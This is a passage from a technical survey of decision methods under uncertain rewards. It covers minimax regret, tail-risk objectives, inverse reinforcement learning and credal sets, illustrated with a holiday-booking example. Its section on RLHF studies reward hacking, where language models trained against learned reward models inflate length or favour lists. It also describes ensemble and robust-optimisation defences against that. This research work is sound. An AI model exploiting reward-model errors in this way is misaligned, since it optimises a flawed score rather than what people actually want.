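Regan and Boutilier, who first presented their method in 2009, represent what the machine knows about the rewards as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each side is a linear inequality, which may come from a bound that a user states, an answer to a question or an observed choice. The machine looks for the policy f with the smallest value of

greatest regret of f = maximum over r and g of (r · g − r · f)

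Here r is any reward function in the polytope, g is any alternative policy, and r · f is the value of f under r. We can picture an adversary who sees f and then picks the reward function and the alternative that make f look worst.

Planners often solve long problems by working backwards one step at a time. This works for maximin if each reward has separate bounds, because the worst case is then every reward at its lower bound. Regan and Boutilier explain that the method does not seem workable for minimax regret, because an adversary who could reset the rewards at each step would have too much power.

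Suppose the assistant books two holidays and gives their rewards equal weight. The cabin has the same unknown value both times, between 0 and 10, and the hotel is worth 4.5 each time.

| Plan | Lowest value | Greatest regret if the cabin has one value | Greatest regret if its value can change between trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel twice | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| One of each | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Cabin twice | 0 | 9 | 9 |

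Letting the cabin's value change between trips doesn't affect the lowest values, but it does change the regrets. For the mixed plan, an adversary working step by step would make the cabin worth 0 on the trip when the assistant books it and 10 on the other trip. No single person has those values, and allowing them would wrongly lead the assistant to book the cabin twice instead of choosing each option once.

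Regan and Boutilier therefore solve for the whole sequence at once. In principle, this requires one constraint for each corner of the polytope, but separate bounds on 50 rewards already give 2^50 corners, about a million billion. They use constraint generation, which adds constraints only as needed. A master program finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, and a second program, the adversary, searches the whole polytope for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. If that regret is higher than the master program's figure, the method adds the new reward function to the list.

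In the holiday example with every probability of "quiet" allowed, the method runs as follows:

1. The list contains only "quiet", so the master program always books the cabin, with a regret of 0.
2. The adversary finds "company", under which the cabin is 10 worse than the tour.
3. With both on the list, the master program splits the bookings evenly between cabin and tour, with a regret of 5 per booking under either.
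4. The adversary finds nothing worse than 5, so the method stops.

At every stage, the true minimax regret lies between the value computed by the master program and the value computed by the adversary. A designer can therefore stop early and still know how far the policy might be from the best one. In tests on random problems, the gap between the two values shrank very quickly at first.

The adversary's search takes the most computation because it involves choosing a reward function and a policy together, and their product is not linear. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that minimising worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Regan and Boutilier found exact solutions practical only for small problems. They also tried an approximation that lets the adversary's policy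 take fractional values. Its average error was well under 10% and did not grow with the number of states. However, it can miss the worst reward function, so the regret it computes may be too low to serve as a guarantee.

A machine can also use a limit on regret to leave a person some choice. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* describes a method that recommends as many actions as possible, provided that the loss stays within a set limit however the person chooses among them over time. In the original holiday example, the greatest regrets over the range from 0.4 to 0.7 were 2 for the cabin, 2.5 for the hotel and 4 for the tour. With a limit of 3, the assistant would offer the cabin and the hotel.

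### Choosing questions that reduce regret

If the remaining regret is too large, the machine can query the user for more information. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the question can be posed as a choice between getting the outcome in question for certain and taking a gamble.

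A simple strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range. Regan and Boutilier prefer to multiply each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's policy, would collect that reward, and then ask about the reward with the largest product. If neither policy would visit a certain resort, the resort's value can't affect the regret between the two policies, however uncertain that value is.

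They compared the strategies on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. The preferred strategy reduced the greatest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50. Most rewards needed no questions, and a few needed up to eight. At the end, the ranges still had 68% of their total width, compared with 16% for the widest-range strategy, which reduced regret more slowly. A machine can therefore identify the best policy without learning most of what a person values.

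A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 rewards. When maximin was used to choose both policies and questions, the questions covered about 68% of the rewards. Although maximin aims for the best worst-case value, the regret method soon achieved better worst-case values on both tests, because its questions removed the uncertainty that mattered most.

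The limit on regret requires no prior, but it holds only if the polytope contains the true reward function. In these simulations, every answer was correct. As Destercke points out, a method that only narrows a set cannot detect a wrong answer until the answers contradict one another and the set is empty. In 100 simulations with 20 pieces of information each, keeping the most trusted group of mutually consistent answers led to a loss of 0.046, compared with 0.233 for a naive correction.

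### Tail averages as maximin

A designer who does have a posterior can use it to limit how much unlikely reward functions matter. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, score each policy by

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the average value over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. The parameter λ sets how much weight the objective gives to expected utility relative to conditional value at risk. If λ = 1, the objective is ordinary expected utility, and if λ = 0, it is conditional value at risk alone.

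In the holiday example, suppose the posterior probability of "quiet" is 0.55 and the tail is the worst 75% of the distribution. For the cabin, the tail consists of the 45% chance that the person values company, worth 0, and 30 percentage points of the 55% chance that they value quiet, worth 10. The mean over the tail is 0.30 × 10 / 0.75 = 4, which is also the cabin's lower expectation when the probability of "quiet" can be as low as 0.4.

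This is no coincidence. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general form, in which the tail mean is the lowest expected value over all distributions q that satisfy

q(r) ≤ p(r) / (1 − α) for every reward function r

where p is the posterior. To make the expected value as low as possible, an adversary gives the worst reward function as much probability as the limit allows, then the next worst, until the total reaches 1. By then the adversary has used up exactly the worst 1 − α of the posterior and scaled it up to a full distribution, so the result is the tail mean. Conditional value at risk is therefore maximin over a credal set around the posterior.

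Because expected values are linear in the probabilities, the mixed objective also equals the lowest expected value over a set of distributions. These are the distributions λp + (1 − λ)q, which form a smaller set around p.

| λ | Range for "quiet" | Cabin's score | Tour's score | Hotel's score | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | Cabin |
| 0.5 | 0.475 to 0.642 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.50 | Cabin |
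| 0 | 0.400 to 0.733 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 4.50 | Hotel |

If the tail is no larger than the probability of the least likely candidate, the set for λ = 0 includes, for each candidate, the distribution that gives it probability 1, and the rule becomes maximin over the feasible reward set. Larger tails prevent an unlikely candidate from determining the policy alone.

This kind of credal set still depends on a single prior. Each candidate's probability can be at most a fixed multiple of its prior probability, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there. When evidence arrives, updating every member of the set also gives a different range from building a new set around the updated posterior. If the person picks the quiet café once, with β = 1, applying Bayes' rule to every member changes the range from 0.400–0.733 to 0.64–0.88. Building a new set around the new posterior of 0.77 gives 0.69–1.

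Another option is value at risk, the highest value that a policy reaches with a given probability. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) proves that the best act by this measure is also a maximin choice over a suitably chosen set of possibilities that contains the truth with that probability. But value at risk does not measure how bad outcomes are outside that set, and Brown and colleagues note that finding the policy that maximizes it is NP-hard.

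The tail mean is much easier to compute. Brown and colleagues draw a few thousand reward functions from the posterior and solve a single linear program for the best policy over the whole list, so no adversary has to search a polytope. Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. The method requires the environment to be the same under every reward function. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also uses a finite list, but allows the transition probabilities to vary too, so one policy can have different visitation frequencies in different environments.

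### Does limited caution work better than the extremes?

Brown and colleagues first tested their method on the problem of when to replace machine parts in a factory. Leaving old parts in place costs little on average but occasionally a great deal. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and a tail of 1%, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four age groups and sometimes in two younger ones. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 had slightly lower expected value but did much better in the tail.

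A later experiment used a grid of red and white cells, with a single demonstration that avoided red on the way to the exit. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much, and it did not cover the whole grid. The new method was compared with two older ones, the maximin method LPAL and the risk-neutral method maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. LPAL never entered red cells, but it was also designed to match how often the demonstrator had visited each colour, so it moved partly at random and did not always leave quickly. The risk-neutral method sometimes cut through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. The new method did better than both on expected value and in the tail of worst outcomes.

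This result is weaker than it looks because Brown and colleagues scored every policy against the same posterior that their own method optimises, which favoured that method. The two older methods also differed from it in more than how they handled risk, since they were designed to match the demonstrator's behaviour.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and unknown environments, where linear programming no longer works. Its algorithm improves a policy in small steps. Before each step, it estimates the policy's value under every sampled reward function and gives extra weight to the functions in the tail, where that value is lowest. These weights are the distribution the adversary chooses from the credal set.

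In one test, a simulated robot had only three comparisons between demonstrations from which to learn to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey area. The robust policy collected 8.4 pieces per episode, while a policy trained for the average reward under the same kind of posterior collected 1.6. The average reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for collecting rubbish, because the demonstrations had not separated the two. Some plausible reward functions penalised the white area, so a cautious robot could not rely on staying there.

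This is better evidence because it counts results that the robot's designer wanted, but Javed and colleagues reported results only for the best value of λ, 0.8. A designer who doesn't know the true reward function can't select λ this way. Training also became unstable when almost all the weight was on the tail. In a navigation task, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail.

### Measuring what the evidence leaves open

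Work from 2025 asks how much a lack of evidence can cost for a particular purpose. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, a reward-learning problem consists of some feedback, which defines a feasible set, and an application, which defines the loss L(r, x) from choosing x when r is the true reward function. They define the "uninformativeness" of the feedback as the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve:

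uninformativeness = minimum over x of [maximum over feasible r of L(r, x)]

The same feedback can be sufficient for one purpose and poor for another. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the person values quiet or company. If it only has to choose between booking the hotel and booking nothing, the uninformativeness is 0, because both types of person prefer the hotel. If it must pick one of the three holidays and measures loss by regret, the uninformativeness is 5.5.

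Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value between the two policies across all feasible reward functions. The midpoint of these two differences is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is half the gap between them. They proved that the data and computation the algorithm needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

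In their example, a driver on a three-lane road values passing balls, squares and triangles at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. After six pieces of feedback, the driver's preference for always steering right over always steering left could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimated it at 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true figure was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward function could have produced an error of 1.64. Because the range includes negative numbers, the feedback did not establish which policy the driver prefers, and a method that returned one reward function would not have shown this.

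The guarantee requires no prior over rewards, but every piece of feedback must be correct, including the stated limits on how suboptimal each demonstrator can be. At least one reward function must also satisfy all the constraints with some margin. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 at each step, which fixes their scale. Rob-ReL compares two given policies and does not search for a new one.

### Large posteriors and their tails

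Methods that compute a posterior over reward functions have usually had to solve the whole planning problem again for each candidate, which limited them to small environments. QVIRL, introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2026, mostly avoids this repeated planning by learning about the long-run value of each action. Rewards can be calculated from these values in one step, whereas calculating the values from rewards requires planning. QVIRL approximates the posterior with bell-shaped distributions.

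They tested it on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each. Its 90% ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time, while those of AVRIL, an earlier fast method, contained it only 52% of the time. They also trained two policies on each method's posterior, one for the average reward and one for the worst tenth. In the table below, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward. The first two columns of scores use the posterior from ValueWalk, a slower and more accurate sampling method, so an average can exceed 100.

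| Posterior used for training | Policy trained for | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior | Under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk | Worst tenth | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | Average | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL | Worst tenth | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | Average | 5.4 | −86.3 | −22.2 |
| AVRIL | Worst tenth | 27.1 | 14.0 | 36.7 |

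With QVIRL, caution lowered the average score by 17 points and raised the score in the worst tenth by less than one point, well within the margin of error. This is probably because QVIRL's approximation is less accurate in the tail than near the mean, and a cautious policy depends on the tail. With AVRIL, whose posterior was badly wrong, caution helped greatly, but the cautious policy was still far worse than either QVIRL policy. These results suggest that a designer should improve the posterior before adding caution.

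QVIRL has no formal guarantee. Its accuracy figures come from demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann rule, so they don't show how well it would perform with people who make other kinds of mistakes.

### Knowing when to stop asking

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) proved the first guarantee for a method of choosing which demonstrations to request from a person who sometimes errs. The machine stops asking once it has a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under its posterior. Until then, it requests demonstrations from the state expected to be most informative about whether its own actions are right, nearly right or wrong.

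The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be a state where the machine's action has a real chance of being clearly wrong. How a person would act there depends on whether that action is wrong, so a demonstration from that state provides some minimum amount of information. The machine's total uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that much information forever.

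The bound is very loose. With 10 states, 2 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about 1.1 million demonstrations. In practice the method needed far fewer. On 10-by-10 grids with two starting points, a version that weights regret by how often the policy visits each state met the standard with ε and δ both at 0.1 by the 50th question. The unweighted version, to which the proof applies, did about as well as earlier methods. As in Regan and Boutilier's experiments, concentrating on states that the policy would visit helped.

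Asking for demonstrations wherever behaviour is hardest to predict can fail completely. One grid contained a "jail" that no action could leave, so a person there would act at random because their choice made no difference. An earlier method kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing. The new method found an optimal policy within 10 questions in all 16 trials.

The guarantee assumes that the machine knows β and has the right prior. An assistant that starts with a 96% probability of "quiet" already meets a 95% standard for booking the cabin, so it asks nothing, even if the 96% has no basis. A designer with a credal set could require the assistant to meet the standard under every prior in the set. In the café example with β = 1, an assistant with a prior of 0.7 reaches 95% after three quiet choices in a row, and one with a prior of 0.4 needs four. Covering the range from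 0.4 to 0.7 would take one more observation than relying on 0.7 alone.

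## Uncertain reward models in language-model training

Chatbot developers also infer people's preferences from their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a neural network called the reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only an estimate, and training hard against it tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. The standard defence is to penalise the language model for moving far from its original version, but this also discourages real improvements and doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

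### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score that any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

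The researchers trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A much larger reward model stood in for people, labelling the training comparisons and judging the final answers. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels because human annotators often disagree.

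One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean score still led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

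The minimum rule resembles maximin but is stricter, because it takes the lowest score for each answer separately. Suppose one reward model scores holidays by the "quiet" values and another by the "company" values. Maximin again prefers a coin toss between the cabin and the tour to the hotel. The minimum rule scores both the cabin and the tour 0, so the toss also gets 0 and the rule prefers the hotel. A language model has many opportunities to hedge by varying its answers across prompts, but the minimum rule doesn't reward this kind of hedging.

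The minimum also depends on each member's zero point. Comparisons don't determine that point, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how they compare. If one member's scores are 10 lower than the others', the minimum may depend on that member alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. They still found the minimum worse overall than the mean, the median or a penalty for disagreement.

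### An adversary who can tilt the scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. Suppose member i gives an answer the score R_i and has weight p_i. An adversary may replace these weights with others, q_i, to make the answer look worse, but pays a cost for changing them:

combined score = minimum over q of [Σ q_i × R_i + κ × Σ q_i × log(q_i / p_i)]

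The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The price κ determines how much the adversary can do. The adversary's best choice is

q_i = p_i × exp(−R_i / κ) / Z, where Z = Σ p_i × exp(−R_i / κ)

With these weights, log(q_i / p_i) equals −R_i/κ − log Z. Substituting this into the cost cancels the scores and leaves

combined score = −κ × log Z

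This is the smooth ambiguity model again, with an aversion of α = 1/κ. If κ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. If κ is close to 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. Expanding it in powers of 1/κ gives

combined score = mean − variance / (2κ) + further terms

The further terms vanish if the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, which leaves the variance rule with λ = 1/(2κ).

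Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten equally weighted reward models, eight of which score a suspicious answer highly while two flag it. If the eight score it 4 and the two score it 0, the mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| κ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without limit | 20% | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 27% | 3.06 | 3.07 |
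| 2 | 65% | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | 0.40 | −1.92 |

The exact formula never goes below 0, because 0 is the lowest score in the ensemble and so the worst the adversary can choose. The variance rule falls below 0 once κ is under 0.4, giving a score that no weighting of the ten models can produce. If all ten models gave a second answer −1, the variance rule at κ = 0.25 would choose it over the first, although every model scores it lower and it is therefore not maximal in the sense used earlier.

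This happens because high scores can increase the variance as well as low ones, and the variance grows with the square of the gap between them. Suppose λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in one of Coste and colleagues' tests. If the eight favourable scores rise from 4 to 10 and the other two stay at 0, the mean rises from 3.2 to 8, but the variance rises from 2.56 to 16. The combined score falls from 1.92 to 0, even though no individual score has fallen.

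The caution comes entirely from the assumption of an adversary, so the derivation does not show that a developer should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula without an adversary, by treating good performance as an event whose probability rises with the reward and averaging over the uncertainty. This reverses the signs, giving κ × log Σ p_i × exp(R_i / κ). At κ = 1 the suspicious answer scores 3.78, above the mean, so disagreement raises its score.

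The developer also has to choose κ. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the weight of the existing penalty for moving away from the original model, although they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes. They recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because more detailed features of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not train a language model to test it.

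### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

Each of these rules is only as good as its uncertainty estimate. Full ensembles also need a lot of memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aimed to avoid. To reduce these demands, many later methods share most of one network among the ensemble members.

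*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods that need less compute. The first trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the second trains eight sets of small adjustments to the language model's own weights. The third runs a single trained model 20 times with random parts switched off, and the fourth computes an approximate posterior for the final layer. *RewardUQ* trained them on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on a separate benchmark. The two methods that needed the most compute used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

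Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the ranges for two answers do not overlap, which is the interval dominance test. The overall measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors:

score = (confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Suppose a method gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 50 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently. Its score is 50/84 − 5/36 = 0.46. Becoming confident about five more correct predictions would add 0.06, while becoming confident about five more wrong ones would subtract 0.14.

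The approximate posterior did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model, in this case on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. In the two models examined more closely, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average.

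These results concern comparisons from a fixed benchmark. *RewardUQ* did not train language models against the uncertain rewards, so it doesn't show how reliable the estimates remain once training pushes a model toward outputs that exploit their errors.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, penalize a language model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour on answers where the reward models disagree. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this method and 80 with the standard one, then judged the results with a larger reward model. With the standard method, 29% of copies ended up worse than the original, compared with 5% with the new one. The average reward rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The new method's benefit was reliability, as the variance between copies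 fell from 0.076 to 0.012.

In six further tests, the rewards came from language models prompted to represent a diverse population, which gave each text a range of scores for its aesthetic value. The share of trained models that did worse than the original fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. But the researchers drew the noisy rewards evenly from each range and treated its midpoint as the truth, so the errors averaged out by design. A wide range here also means that people disagree, rather than that there is doubt about what one person wants.

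Banerjee and colleagues also proved that a version of their method is never more likely than the standard one to produce a model worse than the original. The proof assumes that the reward model's errors average zero and are independent across answers, so it doesn't cover errors that push every reward model in the same direction.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

If all ten reward models give a bad answer a score of 4, the mean, the minimum and the tilted formula all give 4, and the variance is 0. Being cautious about disagreement therefore doesn't lower the answer's score.

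Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the ensemble members' common origins matter. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained each version as a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more and tended to overrate the same answers.

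For summaries of online posts, with the largest models and the mean rule, a separate and larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original model's output in the following share of cases:

| Reward model used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |

Even the more varied ensembles shared serious errors. In a test of helpful dialogue, the reward models learned to score lists higher, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. In the summary task, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers.

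Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers unlike any in the reward models' training data. Training the language model moves it towards those unfamiliar answers, on which the reward models can all make the same error.

These experiments are relevant to uncertainty about the prior because pretraining, much like a prior, shapes a reward model's scores where the data don't determine them. Changing the pretraining seed therefore varies something like the prior, and it produced more disagreement and better results. But all five versions had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text, so they covered only a narrow part of the range of possible priors.

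The members usually share a model of human choice as well. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes two models of how people compare short sequences of behaviour. People prefer the sequence with the higher total reward under the first model, and the sequence whose actions fall least short of the best available under the second. Suppose one sequence shows a traveller enjoying a good lunch and then taking the wrong road, and another shows a dull drive in the right direction. The first model can predict that people will prefer the sequence with the lunch, whereas the second predicts that they will prefer the drive.

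If people judge in the second way but the developer assumes the first, the learned reward approximates each action's advantage, which is how it compares with the best action. Maximising this reward still gives the right policy in the original environment, but may not in a new one, because an action's advantage depends on where the action leads. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble would not reveal this error if they all assumed the first model.

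### Optimising against every correlated reward

Another approach starts from a set of possible rewards without using an ensemble. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward and the learned reward, called the proxy, have a correlation of r on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the original language model. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, and they can differ greatly on behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. The method gives none of these functions more weight than another and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across them.

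They put every candidate on the same scale by fixing its mean and variance under the reference policy, much like the equal-variance rule for comparing value functions. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the worst case for a policy has an exact formula:

worst case = r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here P is the policy's average proxy reward and D is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how much their behaviour differs.

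Suppose the original language model gives four answers equally often, and the proxy scores two of them 1 and the other two −1. A policy that always gives the same high-scoring answer has P = 1 and D = 3. With r = 0.4, its worst case is −0.90, so it could be much worse than the original, which averages 0. A policy that gives each high-scoring answer half the time also has P = 1, but its D is 1 and its worst case is 0.4. It is guaranteed to improve on the original because any error in the proxy's score for one of the two answers must be offset by an opposite error for the other. Always giving one answer is guaranteed to be an improvement only if r is above about 0.82.

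The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. For anything else, the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks and on language-model training. In the language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. An ensemble of five small reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the original model and scored lower than the new method in the worst case. This comparison favours the new method because the ensemble used the mean, the least cautious of the three rules, and because the worst-case measure was the one the new method optimises.

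The method also depends on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language model. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. Like the bounds of a credal set, r reflects the designer's judgement about how wrong the estimate could be.

### How close is this to a credal set?

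Most ensemble methods are closer to a single distribution than to a credal set. Methods that use the mean, the variance or the tilted formula weight the members equally and may also penalize disagreement. Taking the minimum uses no weights, but it does not make the members represent different priors.

In the holiday example, five assistants with the same prior of 0.55 and the same assumption that β = 1 will all agree after seeing the person pick the quiet café once, whether or not 0.55 was a good prior. A designer who is unsure of both the prior and the model of choice could combine priors of 0.4 and 0.7 with two explanations, that the person chose with β = 1 or that a friend chose. The four combinations give probabilities of 0.40, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.86.

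Machine learning researchers have built systems of this kind for other purposes. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes credal Bayesian deep learning, which applies Bayes' rule to every pairing of a prior and a likelihood from two finite sets and uses the resulting set of posteriors to represent uncertainty in predictions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan with lower expectations over a set of models, using a related theory that adds an offset to each probability distribution. Neither paper applies its method to models of human preferences. Liu and colleagues come closer because they use an unweighted set of reward functions, but they build it around one proxy and do not update a set of priors on people's choices.

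It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model with a true credal set of preference models. A developer could do this by training a separate reward model for each combination of prior and choice model, then training the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among them. Three priors and two choice models would require six reward models. Their scores would be harder to put on a common scale than those from copies of one model, because some would estimate total reward and others would estimate how far each action falls short of the best.

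## How agents with many priors learn and keep to plans

An assistant that keeps several priors (a credal set) has to decide when to ask the person a question and how to act on the answer. It may refuse a free answer, or even accept a loss to avoid learning it, which an assistant with a single prior never has a reason to do.

### Free information with one prior

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. The theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility under one prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Information is free if the agent can choose from the same acts after learning it, and learning it doesn't change how good any outcome is.

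An agent that doesn't learn has to choose one act for every possible piece of evidence e. An agent that learns can choose a different act for each:

without learning: maximum over a of Σ_e P(e) × EU(a | e)

with learning: Σ_e P(e) × [maximum over a of EU(a | e)]

The second value is at least as high because, for each e, the best act given e is at least as good as the act that was best overall. It is strictly higher if some possible evidence would change the choice.

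In the holiday example with a prior of 0.55, the assistant would book the cabin, which has an expected value of 5.5. Suppose it can first see the person choose between the quiet café and the busy one, with β = 1. The person chooses the quiet café with probability 0.52, which raises the cabin's expected value to 7.7. If they choose the busy one, the tour becomes the best option, with an expected value of 6.9. The average over both outcomes is 7.3, so watching first adds 1.8 to the expected value of booking immediately.

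Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The theorem doesn't cover information that spoils an outcome. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone who offers to name the murderer before you decide whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express*.

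### An answer that widens the range

Now suppose that exactly half of the agency's customers want quiet, so the probability of "quiet" is 0.5. The tour is sold out, which leaves the cabin, worth 5, and the hotel, worth 4.5. The person has truthfully answered one question on a form, which asked either "Do you want a quiet holiday?" or "Do you want a lively holiday?" The assistant can read the reply but not the question. Let t be the probability that the form asked about quiet, in which case "yes" means the person wants quiet. The designer knows only that t lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the wording did not depend on the person.

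By Bayes' rule, the probability of "quiet" is t after a "yes" and 1 − t after a "no". Either way, it now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The cabin's expected utility then ranges from 1 to 9, so an assistant using maximin books the hotel whatever the reply. If it looks ahead, it can see that reading the reply leads to the hotel, worth 4.5, while leaving it unread leads to the cabin, worth 5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 in utility to avoid reading the reply, even though the reply is free.

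This is dilation, which appeared in an earlier section when rival models of human choice turned a single prior into a range. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied the conditions that produce it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, described it as a uniform loss of precision that conflicts with the result of Ramsey and Good.

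In the holiday example, the range widens because a "yes" is evidence for quiet under some priors and against it under others. If t were between 0.6 and 0.9, "yes" would be evidence for quiet under every prior. The assistant would then book the cabin after a "yes" and the hotel after a "no". That plan is worth at least 5.25 in advance, so the assistant would want to read the reply. Dilation can be harmless. If t were between 0.46 and 0.54, either reply would widen the range slightly, but the cabin would still be worth at least 4.6 and the booking wouldn't change.

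Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. An assistant that ignored the reply would book the cabin and lose nothing, but it would need some reason to keep ignoring the reply after reading it.

### Is dilation a mistake?

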